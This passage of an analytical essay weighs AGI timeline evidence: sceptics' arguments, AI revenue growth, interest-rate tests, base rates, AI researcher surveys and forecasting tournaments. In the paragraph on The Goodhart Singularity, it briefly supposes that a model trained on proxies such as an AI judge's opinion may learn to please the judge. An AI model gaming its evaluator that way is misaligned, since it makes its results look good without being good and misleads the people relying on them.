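Notes do help a model somewhat. It can keep recent work in its context window, the text it can consider at once. Todd puts an hour of human reasoning at about 10,000 tokens, so a window of a million tokens would hold about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Beyond that, the model has to rely on summaries or searches of its own records, or the company has to retrain it. Todd thinks longer windows and more pretraining might be enough, but that depends on how much of a job's knowledge people can write down, which varies greatly between, say, tax law and managing a difficult team.

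Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks AI is missing a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict what its actions will do. He doubts that AI can learn this from text, and favours training systems to predict events in an abstract form from video and other sensory data. In 2022 he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could say fairly consistently what would happen to the object.

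LeCun's example failed, but his broader claim might still be right, since answering a question about a table is easier than acting sensibly in a kitchen. Mona's mistake with the 120 eggs looks like a failure to imagine anyone cooking them. But Mona could equally have forgotten what equipment the café had, which would support Patel instead, and the mistake alone doesn't show which ability was missing.

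*The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay Todd links to, makes a third argument, that AI will need data that takes years to collect. The title recalls Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. A model trained on quick substitutes for success, such as an AI judge's opinion of a business plan, may learn to please the judge. Somebody has to carry out the plans and wait to find out which ones work. A million copies of a model can try a million plans at once, but if each takes a year to show results and the model needs ten rounds of trial and correction, learning still takes ten years. Inc. Russia points out that experiments in physics, chemistry and biology have the same problem, because AI can't shorten the time they take.

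Todd also cites a reply, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*. The delay could be shorter for at least two reasons. Companies, hospitals and governments already hold decades of records of decisions and their results. A better learner would also need fewer rounds, so if AI learned four times as much from each one, the ten years would become two and a half. AI research is less affected by this problem than most fields because many experiments give results in hours or weeks.

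### Whether AI could find what it lacks

That last point matters for the sceptic's conclusion that AI stays a tool. Even if the three premises hold today, AI might help researchers find a method for continual learning or a better way to learn from few examples. To do that, it would need to be good at AI research, which is only partly checkable.

Wiblin points out that the best evidence so far that AI speeds up this research comes from coding and similar tasks. Writing good code doesn't show that AI can choose which questions to study or recognise a promising result. He thinks the messier parts of the work could easily lag behind the coding by many years.

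In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview's headline success rate of 64% came from cases where staff already thought they had taken a wrong turn. Where staff thought they had chosen well, AI proposed something better only 20% of the time, and AI models did the judging. However, Anthropic also reports that Claude now succeeds at about 75% of its harder open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months earlier.

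Nobody knows how good AI's judgement would have to be. Wiblin asks whether it would need the insight of a star researcher, or whether enormous numbers of fast but mediocre AI researchers would be enough. If numbers are enough, AI could work out how to gain the abilities it lacks while it is still bad at running a café. If they aren't, progress will still depend on the few people who can tell which ideas are worth trying.

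## Evidence from revenue, productivity, financial markets and history

Revenue avoids some of the problems with tests because customers pay for useful AI work, including work that a program can't check. Todd's 80,000 Hours article calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game and extrapolates it before turning to time horizons.

### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Revenue at the leading AI companies tripled in 2024 and grew 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was growing 5.5-fold a year, and Todd estimates that it is now about $100 billion a year. It would have to grow a hundredfold to reach $10 trillion. That would happen at the end of 2030 if revenue tripled each year (ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.2 years), or in mid-2029 if it kept growing 5.5-fold a year (2.7 years).

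Todd thinks a system that earned $10 trillion would probably be close to AGI, in the sense that it could do most remote work. He admits the figure is an order-of-magnitude guess: $100 trillion would nearly match world output, and $1 trillion seems too little. White-collar wages are about a quarter of world output, or $25 trillion. But AI able to do all that work would take time to spread and would make the work cheaper, so AI companies might earn $10 trillion or less. If they competed hard on price, AGI could arrive while revenue was still far below Todd's threshold.

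Growth could also stop early. If AI stops gaining abilities, the companies will run out of new tasks to sell, and free models that anyone can download will catch up and reduce their profit margins. Computing power also limits growth. The industry's total supply grows about threefold a year, so for revenue to grow 5.5-fold, each unit of computing power must bring in 1.8 times as much revenue every year. By the time revenue reached $10 trillion, each unit would have to bring in five times as much as today. Better algorithms could supply much of that increase by letting a chip do more paid work, but competition might force companies to pass the gain on to customers. The threefold rate is therefore safer to extrapolate, and at that rate revenue would reach $10 trillion at the very end of 2030.

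The revenue figures are unaudited. Most are run rates, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, and they come from company statements or unnamed sources. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion. In August a source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Those figures add up to $135 billion, a third more than Todd's total, but starting from that sum would bring the 2030 date forward by only three months.

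Run rates can also make a short burst of growth look like a trend. In early July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualized rate of 116-fold over the previous three months. At that pace, its run rate would have risen from $47 billion in May to about $230 billion by the end of September, more than Todd's figure for all the leading companies combined. Wiblin warned that the averages covered very short periods.

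His argument that demand is real is stronger. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so the company doesn't seem to be selling below cost to grow. But people disagree about which costs to include in that calculation.

### What buyers get for the money

The number of businesses using AI is growing much more slowly than AI revenue. The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to August 2026 articles by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and Alex Tabarrok. That is an annual growth rate of about a third. Unless sales to consumers or to other countries follow a very different pattern, most of the new revenue must come from existing customers spending far more.

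Higher spending hasn't yet shown up widely in profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Research on software suggests one reason. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Some of the extra code may be waiting for human review, and some may go into programs nobody wants. But download counts exclude tools that companies build for their own use, so the benefit could be larger than those counts suggest.

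Economists also have a more hopeful explanation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on a productivity "J-curve". Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganising, an investment that official statistics mostly miss, and the measured gains come later. In the early years, a technology following a J-curve looks much the same as a disappointing one. Flat profits are therefore good evidence that AI isn't yet transforming most businesses, but weak evidence about what it will be able to do in 2030.

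### The interest-rate test

At the start of 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices reflect investors' expectations about transformative AI, since anyone who buys a 30-year bond is taking a view on the next 30 years. They concluded that investors expected transformative AI to be a long way off.

Their argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If either belief became common, savings would shrink and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. The usual formula is

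r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they die), g is expected growth, and σ measures how much they want to even out their consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates through the time discount rate, ρ. If you think humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the year, you would expect to repay a one-year loan only half the time, so you would break even borrowing at an interest rate of 100%.

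To put numbers on this, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI brings extinction 15% of the time and 30% annual growth otherwise. They calculated how much different timelines should add to the 30-year real rate:

| Chance of transformative AI, seen from the start of 2023 | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
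| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in their data had never passed 5%. They concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines under ten years.

The rate has doubled since then. It reached 3.19% on 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026) ("US bonds"), an article on a German investment site. If AI explained the whole 1.6-point rise, the model would imply roughly a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If investors shared Todd's median date, which is in the early 2030s, the model would predict a rise of 6.5 to 13 points.

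Expectations about AI probably don't explain the whole rise in bond yields. Investors quoted in Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) attribute much of it to heavy borrowing. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. A second *US-Anleihen* article attributes the November increase to expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise rates. Borrowing to build data centres reflects optimism about AI, but the data centres can be profitable without growth anywhere near 30%.

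Halperin still thought in March 2026 that markets were not expecting explosive growth soon. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he says the interest-rate test can rule out only extreme scenarios. He thinks growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates, even though it would be exceptional by recent standards. Growth in the late 1990s reached only about 4%.

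### How bonds react to new models

If the theory is right, interest rates should rise when investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

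To check whether chance could explain this, they picked random dates within each year 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they got a p-value of 0.04 for the window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but 0.13 for the 30-day window. The longer window also leaves no unaffected days in 2025 to compare with, because every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of some release. Their regression handles the overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add together.

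The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier. This makes it more likely that AI news caused the falls, but it doesn't show what investors concluded from that news. In a standard model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points.

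In other models, faster expected growth can explain the same falls in yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, James Paron and the Substack writer thetwocents, points out that faster growth brings the US government much more tax but requires little extra spending. This makes government debt safer, so investors accept lower yields on it. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth could lower yields by 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. On that basis, a 0.1-point fall in yields would require only about 0.014 points of extra annual productivity growth.

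*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) built on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. They report that Björkegren found yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose parameters anyone can download. A general expectation of explosive growth would not easily explain that difference, unless investors think the two kinds of release lead to very different economies.

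### Who sets the price

There are serious objections to Chow and colleagues' test, which relies on a claim about real interest rates. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen's "third law", which says that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong.

The biggest complication is inequality, because whether AI raises or lowers interest rates depends on who ends up owning it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to become poorer. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete for a share of future AI wealth, which pushes rates up before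 the AI arrives.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that prices reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so a very rich minority's desires would dominate, and that 30% growth couldn't happen without benefiting most of the economy. The second argument is weaker for a milder acceleration like Maresca's.

Growth might also make people want to save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI led to something that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save to afford it. People who fear extinction but aren't certain of it also have reason to avoid running up debts, because they might survive and have to repay them.

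Chow and colleagues estimated that if short timelines were right, investors could make $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds, and they doubted that traders would leave such a large mispricing uncorrected. But a trader who correctly expects transformative AI in 2032 could go bankrupt in 2028 if interest rates fall first, and no one would be alive to collect on a bet that pays out after human extinction. The market for inflation-linked US government bonds is also fairly small. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, puts it at $2.16 trillion, under 7% of the government's marketable debt, and the Federal Reserve holds more than a sixth of those inflation-linked bonds.

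*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) proposed that if investors expected AGI, they would bid up shares in companies that build or complement it and sell shares in those it could replace. But Chow and colleagues note that share prices can't reflect a fear of extinction, as rising interest rates could, and that the higher rates that come with rapid growth might even push share prices down. High share prices for AI companies are also as consistent with an ordinary, very profitable technology as with AGI.

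The test is therefore moderate evidence that most investors don't expect 30% growth within a decade. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do most cognitive work, because investors could expect AI to reach that point by 2030 and still expect the economy to change slowly.

### Arguments for several decades

Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which Epoch AI published in 2025, is mainly about what AI will be able to do. Todd calls it probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. Erdil expects AI that can fully replace remote workers around 2045 or later. He thinks people overestimate how close it is because they notice only the next missing ability, then discover others once AI has gained it. In the past, new abilities have come with enormous increases in compute, which can't continue for long after 2030. He also doubts that AI could make up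 for slower compute growth by speeding up its own research, because research needs experiments as well as ideas.

Events in 2026 weakened parts of this case. Coding agents became dependable enough for everyday use sooner than a slow accumulation of abilities would suggest, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. But compute growth is still expected to slow, and it is still uncertain how well automated researchers can do without experiments. The café and shop experiments also fit Erdil's point about missing abilities fairly well. He does expect, however, that AI will bring explosive growth once it can do all this work.

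*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mostly about AI's effects. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slower process in which people adopt those products and reorganise their work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

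The adoption figures from 2026 mostly support them. Revenue growth counts somewhat against them, because customers are increasing their spending on AI far faster than factory owners bought electric motors. But spending is only the first stage of reorganising a business.

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would delay transformative AI more under some definitions than others. Karnofsky's definition requires the change to actually happen, so slow adoption pushes back the date. Cotra's is based on what AI would do if people used it wherever it was profitable, which leaves out most of the delay. Slow adoption elsewhere also wouldn't stop an AI company from automating its own research, because the company can start using a new model the same day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can't pick up much of the unwritten knowledge in a job without being used in that job. If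 so, slow adoption should delay AGI too.

A third argument is that most of the economy is limited by things other than thinking. If white-collar work makes up a quarter of the economy and AI did all of it instantly and for free, while nothing else changed, the formula for partial automation gives a maximum gain in output of a third (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33). Ordinary growth of 2.5% a year produces the same gain in about 12 years. For a larger gain, AI would have to improve physical work by designing better robots and factories, which people or machines would then have to build.

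*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the same limit in a formal model. As long as some essential tasks still need people, the supply of human thinking limits growth, and workers move into those tasks and earn more. Once AI can do everything, growth probably accelerates, but physical capital becomes the constraint. Todd accepts that robotics is behind and would take longer to deploy. He adds that innovation may depend on people learning by doing throughout the economy, in which case a shortage of robots would slow science too.

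### Base rates

Another way to forecast AGI is to ignore nearly everything about AI, as Tom Davidson did in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2021. He imagined someone who knows only that researchers began trying to build AGI in 1956, that they haven't succeeded, and roughly how often comparable efforts succeed.

In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. If p is the chance of success in the first year and n is the number of failed years so far, then

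chance of success next year = 1 / (1/p + n)

Each failed year lowers the chance a little, because it suggests the problem is harder. Davidson's central value for p was 1 in 300. After 70 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370, and the chance for the four years from 2027 to 2030 is about 1%.

To choose p, he looked at how often other ambitious projects succeed, including efforts to build technologies that a scientific field has set as a goal and to resolve famous mathematical conjectures. The value of p depends heavily on which events AGI is compared with. If AGI belongs with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, p is tiny, because there have been only two such events in about 10,000 years. If it belongs with the goals of well-funded research fields, p might be 1 in 100, which would roughly double the chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

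The result depends even more on what counts as an attempt. A year of AI research in 1960, with a few dozen people and hardly any computing power, was presumably less likely to produce AGI than a year now. If we count research effort instead of years, and the next four years bring as much AI research as the previous 70, the same starting value of 1 in 300 gives a 16% chance by the end of 2030 instead of 1%. Davidson considered versions based on calendar years, research effort and compute. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

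These figures are starting points that deliberately leave out how capable AI has become, so Davidson's 8% is not an alternative to a forecast that uses time horizons or revenue. But the starting point affects how much evidence a forecaster needs. Moving from 16% to 40% takes evidence that is about 3.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, while moving from 1% to 40% takes evidence that is about 60 times as likely.

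## Surveys of AI researchers

Davidson deliberately calculated his base rates without using anything AI researchers know about their own field. Surveys are one way to include that knowledge. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, in work led by Katja Grace. Dates quoted as the view of "AI experts" often come from one of these surveys.

### Who takes part

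For the 2023 round, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, to attract people less interested in the subject. About 15% is the share who took part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey.

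The results could still be skewed if the other 85% hold different views. People who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than others did, but they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, so full participation would have made the forecast date slightly earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite possibility, that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That is plausible, since people who doubt a field are less likely to make a career in it.

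A bigger problem is that the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so the surveys probably reach too few of their staff, which probably makes the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff have seen unreleased models, but many also have a financial interest in AI's success, so including more of them wouldn't necessarily make the surveys more accurate.

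### How answers become a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. AI Impacts asks half of them how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to get a smooth curve that gives a probability for every future year.

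A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found some very poor fits. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves that match every answer exactly still produce almost the same overall result.

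The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging people's years doesn't work, because a few respondents typed in enormous numbers. The median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts therefore averages the probabilities for each year and reports when that average reaches 50%. Here is how this works for three invented respondents:

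| | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2047 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| Respondent B | 5% | 45% | 90% |
| Respondent C | 1% | 15% | 60% |
| Mean | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Median | 5% | 45% | 90% |

The survey would report 2047, although A expects HLMI long before then and C long after. The mean probability of HLMI by 2030 is more than three times the median, because A's high estimate raises it. By 2100, the mean is below the median because of C's low estimate. Adamczewski found that, for every milestone he checked, the mean likewise gives more weight than the median to both very early and very late arrival. He uses the median but has very low confidence that it is the better choice. A reader who cares about 2030 should know whether a chart shows the mean or the median.

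The four rounds produced these dates using the mean:

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a 2026 article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

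It published that round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. The newest date in the table therefore comes from before coding agents became dependable enough for everyday use and before any of the company data on automated research.

### Why full automation comes so much later

HLMI covers every task, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, but in 2023 respondents put full automation 69 years later. The two questions went to randomly chosen respondents, so a difference in who answered can't explain the gap. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know what caused it.

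They do point to differences in how the questions were asked. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

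The form of the answer also has a large effect. Researchers asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040. Those asked to give the probability for a given year put it in 2057. AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. Within one month, researchers from the same population gave dates ranging from 2040 to 2116 for nearly the same event, depending on how AI Impacts asked.

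There is some support for Todd's explanation that respondents may not have thought hard about the questions. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether they really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and then leave human jobs in place for generations. He suspects they assumed life would carry on at its normal pace. Their other answers fit this suspicion. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would be 30 years after.

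But careless answers would be a reason to distrust the early date as well. The people who said 2047 came from the same population as those who said 2116 and had no more training in forecasting. The question about full automation arguably made people think harder, since they had to consider particular jobs first. Adamczewski found that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the later one, and he objects that publishing two results leaves room for selective interpretation. He combines the two results into a single estimate, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

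Averaging the answers to the two questions doesn't solve the problem either. If respondents misunderstood one question, the average mixes a considered answer with a mistaken one, and there is no particular reason to think 2073 is right. Adamczewski himself is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement.

One other result supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Projecting those answers forward at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. However, each estimate covers only one research area, and machines couldn't do everything until the slowest areas reached human level. Overall, the sceptics are right that the survey gives no good reason to prefer 2047 to 2116.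 We can still reject 2116, but only on other grounds, such as the evidence from time horizons.

Changes between rounds are easier to interpret than the dates, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost identical. Both dates shifted earlier in the 2023 round and again in the 2024 round. The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the 2023 shift, since researchers from the four venues added that year held similar opinions to the rest. In total, the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier over about two and a half years.

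A forecaster who expects to move an estimate earlier next year should move it now. The repeated moves to earlier dates suggest that researchers were reacting to each year's news without considering what it implied about the next year's, and that their 2024 answers may still have been too late. This is weak evidence because it rests on only two revisions. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly changed, and the date for full automation moved back by 28 years.

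### Predictions about particular tasks

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI yet, but the surveys also ask about narrower tasks. The 2023 survey listed 39 of them. It counted a task as feasible once a leading lab with ample funding could get AI to do it in under a year, and asked respondents to estimate when that would be. Each task received about 250 estimates. For all but six tasks, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that the task would be feasible within ten years.

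The surveyed researchers were too cautious about some software tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. The 2023 respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. Current coding agents can probably do both, which would make those forecasts reasonable or slightly late.

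The largest error seems to be in mathematics. Respondents put proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem among the four most distant tasks on the list, along with writing a machine learning paper and wiring a house. Three years later, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts with new results by one model, many of them formally checked. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, may count as well, but he chose the approach, and the survey was about what AI could do on its own.

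Some forecasts also appear to have been too early. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, 15 had later predicted dates in 2023, which suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about some of them. But part of this shift is an artefact of the survey design. AI Impacts kept tasks on the list whether or not AI could already do them, and respondents who are asked how many years a task will take can hardly give a date in the past.

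Even if researchers clearly tend to underestimate progress in code and mathematics, that wouldn't show that their HLMI date is too late by a similar amount. HLMI also requires physical work such as wiring a house, and AI proving theorems sooner than expected is weak evidence about when robots will be able to do that.

Accuracy over a short period may not show who is right about the long run either, because a person can predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about how much further AI has to go. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares participants in a different survey, who had forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

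### Whether current methods are enough

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, for its report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

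A substantial majority thus doubts one route to AGI, but the question didn't include a date. Someone who thinks AI needs a new idea might expect researchers to find it in three years or in 50, and someone who thinks scaling would work might still expect money or electricity to run out first. "Current approaches" is also ambiguous. In early 2025, companies had only recently begun large-scale training of models to reason, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that was already a current approach. If a company later gives its models continual learning, some of the 76% will call it the missing breakthrough and others an extension of earlier methods.

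A survey by Cybernews, a technology news site, shows how little the two questions have to do with each other. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. These are the results on AGI, as given in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk"):

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
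| AGI could arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| AGI will take three to five years | 19.4% |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% |
| AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |

In the top three rows, a total of 68 people think that AGI exists or will exist within five years. In another row, 54 people think it requires a breakthrough. Since only 103 people took part, at least 19 must have given both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon. Others may have contradicted themselves, presumably without noticing, by saying that AGI exists and that it requires a breakthrough.

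The claim that AGI already exists depends heavily on the definition. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. A wide range is much less than almost all, so someone could reasonably think that GPT-6 Astra qualifies while knowing that it would do an office manager's job poorly. No one could reasonably think that it qualifies as HLMI, which includes physical work. Respondents set a higher bar for superintelligence. Only 5.9% thought it already existed, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* ("Does AI threaten humanity?") reports that 69.6% thought it would take a breakthrough.

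The sample is also small. If Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about eight percentage points. That margin doesn't account for differences between the respondents and AI researchers in general, and contributing to a preprint was enough to qualify. OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts in the middle of the survey, which may have affected the answers. The result is decent evidence that a noticeable minority of researchers will now apply the word "AGI" to existing systems. It doesn't establish whether that minority is a tenth of the field or a third, and it isn't comparable with the AI Impacts dates.

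### How widely researchers disagree

AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable, and calls them rough estimates. The surveys are much better at showing how much researchers disagree, which the published medians don't show.

In Adamczewski's combined analysis of the 2023 answers, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048. For full automation of labour by 2080 and by 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so few respondents held a view close to the average.

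In 2023, many researchers already considered HLMI by 2030 a serious possibility. Among those asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, about 15% said 2030 or earlier, and about as many said 2073 or later. When AI Impacts averaged all respondents' probability curves, the chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2031. The survey's 2047 figure therefore doesn't mean that AI researchers have ruled out 2030.

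The falling dates also don't show that researchers are coming to agree; individual forecasts had not converged in the 2023 survey. The published chart has a narrower band of uncertainty around the 2023 forecast than around the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, which gives a more precise estimate of the average view.

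## Forecasts by trained forecasters and forecasting teams

AI researchers know their subject, but few have practised forecasting. Superforecasters earned the name by answering short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, with unusual accuracy. Few of them specialise in AI. Since 2020, several groups of practised forecasters have estimated when AGI will arrive, and their estimates differ by decades.

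### 1% or 31% by 2030

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

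One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Another was when a single "advanced AI" would pass tests like Metaculus's for general AI, but with learning an old Atari game in place of assembling a model car. That is an easier target, although 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same. The median answers were:

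| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Advanced AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, so their 9% deserves little weight. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, but the spread of their answers shrank by about 40% during the tournament, so these answers are not 30 independent judgements.

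The superforecasters also weren't very consistent. In a follow-up survey that offered no rewards for accuracy, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or change the world as deeply. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance of this happening by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since any such year before 2070 also falls before 2100. The difference is small, but it suggests that they hadn't thought about explosive growth as carefully as they do about elections.

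The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 21 January 2023, eight forecasters from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record, met to update their own forecasts of when AGI would arrive. They defined AGI as a system that could pass for a well-informed person with access to experts, even when judges tried hard to expose it. On average, they gave a 31% chance that AGI would arrive by 2030, with individual answers from 20% to 40%, and their median dates averaged 2041 (Samotsvety, 2023). The group does not mention any scoring or prizes.

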